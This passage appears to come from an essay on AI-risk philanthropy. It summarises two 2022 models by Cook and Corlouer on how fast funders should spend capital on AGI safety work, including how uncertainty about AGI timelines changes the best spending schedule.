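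Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, built a much more detailed model of the timing. It includes diminishing returns, growth in the funders' capital, uncertainty about when AGI will arrive, and a possible "fire alarm" shortly before AGI, after which the funder wants to spend everything that is left. They tentatively concluded that funders as a group should spend at least 5% of their capital each year on reducing AI risk, and in some cases up to 35%, compared with actual spending of at most 3%. In most cases, their best schedule did 5% to 15% better than spending only the interest.

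Uncertainty about when AGI will arrive can matter as much as uncertainty about difficulty. *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook, 2022) extended the model to a funder who is nearly certain that AGI is a moderate time away, then becomes nearly certain that it will come soon. On Cook's best guesses, changing the spending schedule to fit the new belief improved the result by 40%. Adjusting the schedule after the opposite change in belief improved it by 20%. These results suggest that a funder who saves money for better evidence about alignment should also plan for AGI arriving before that evidence does.
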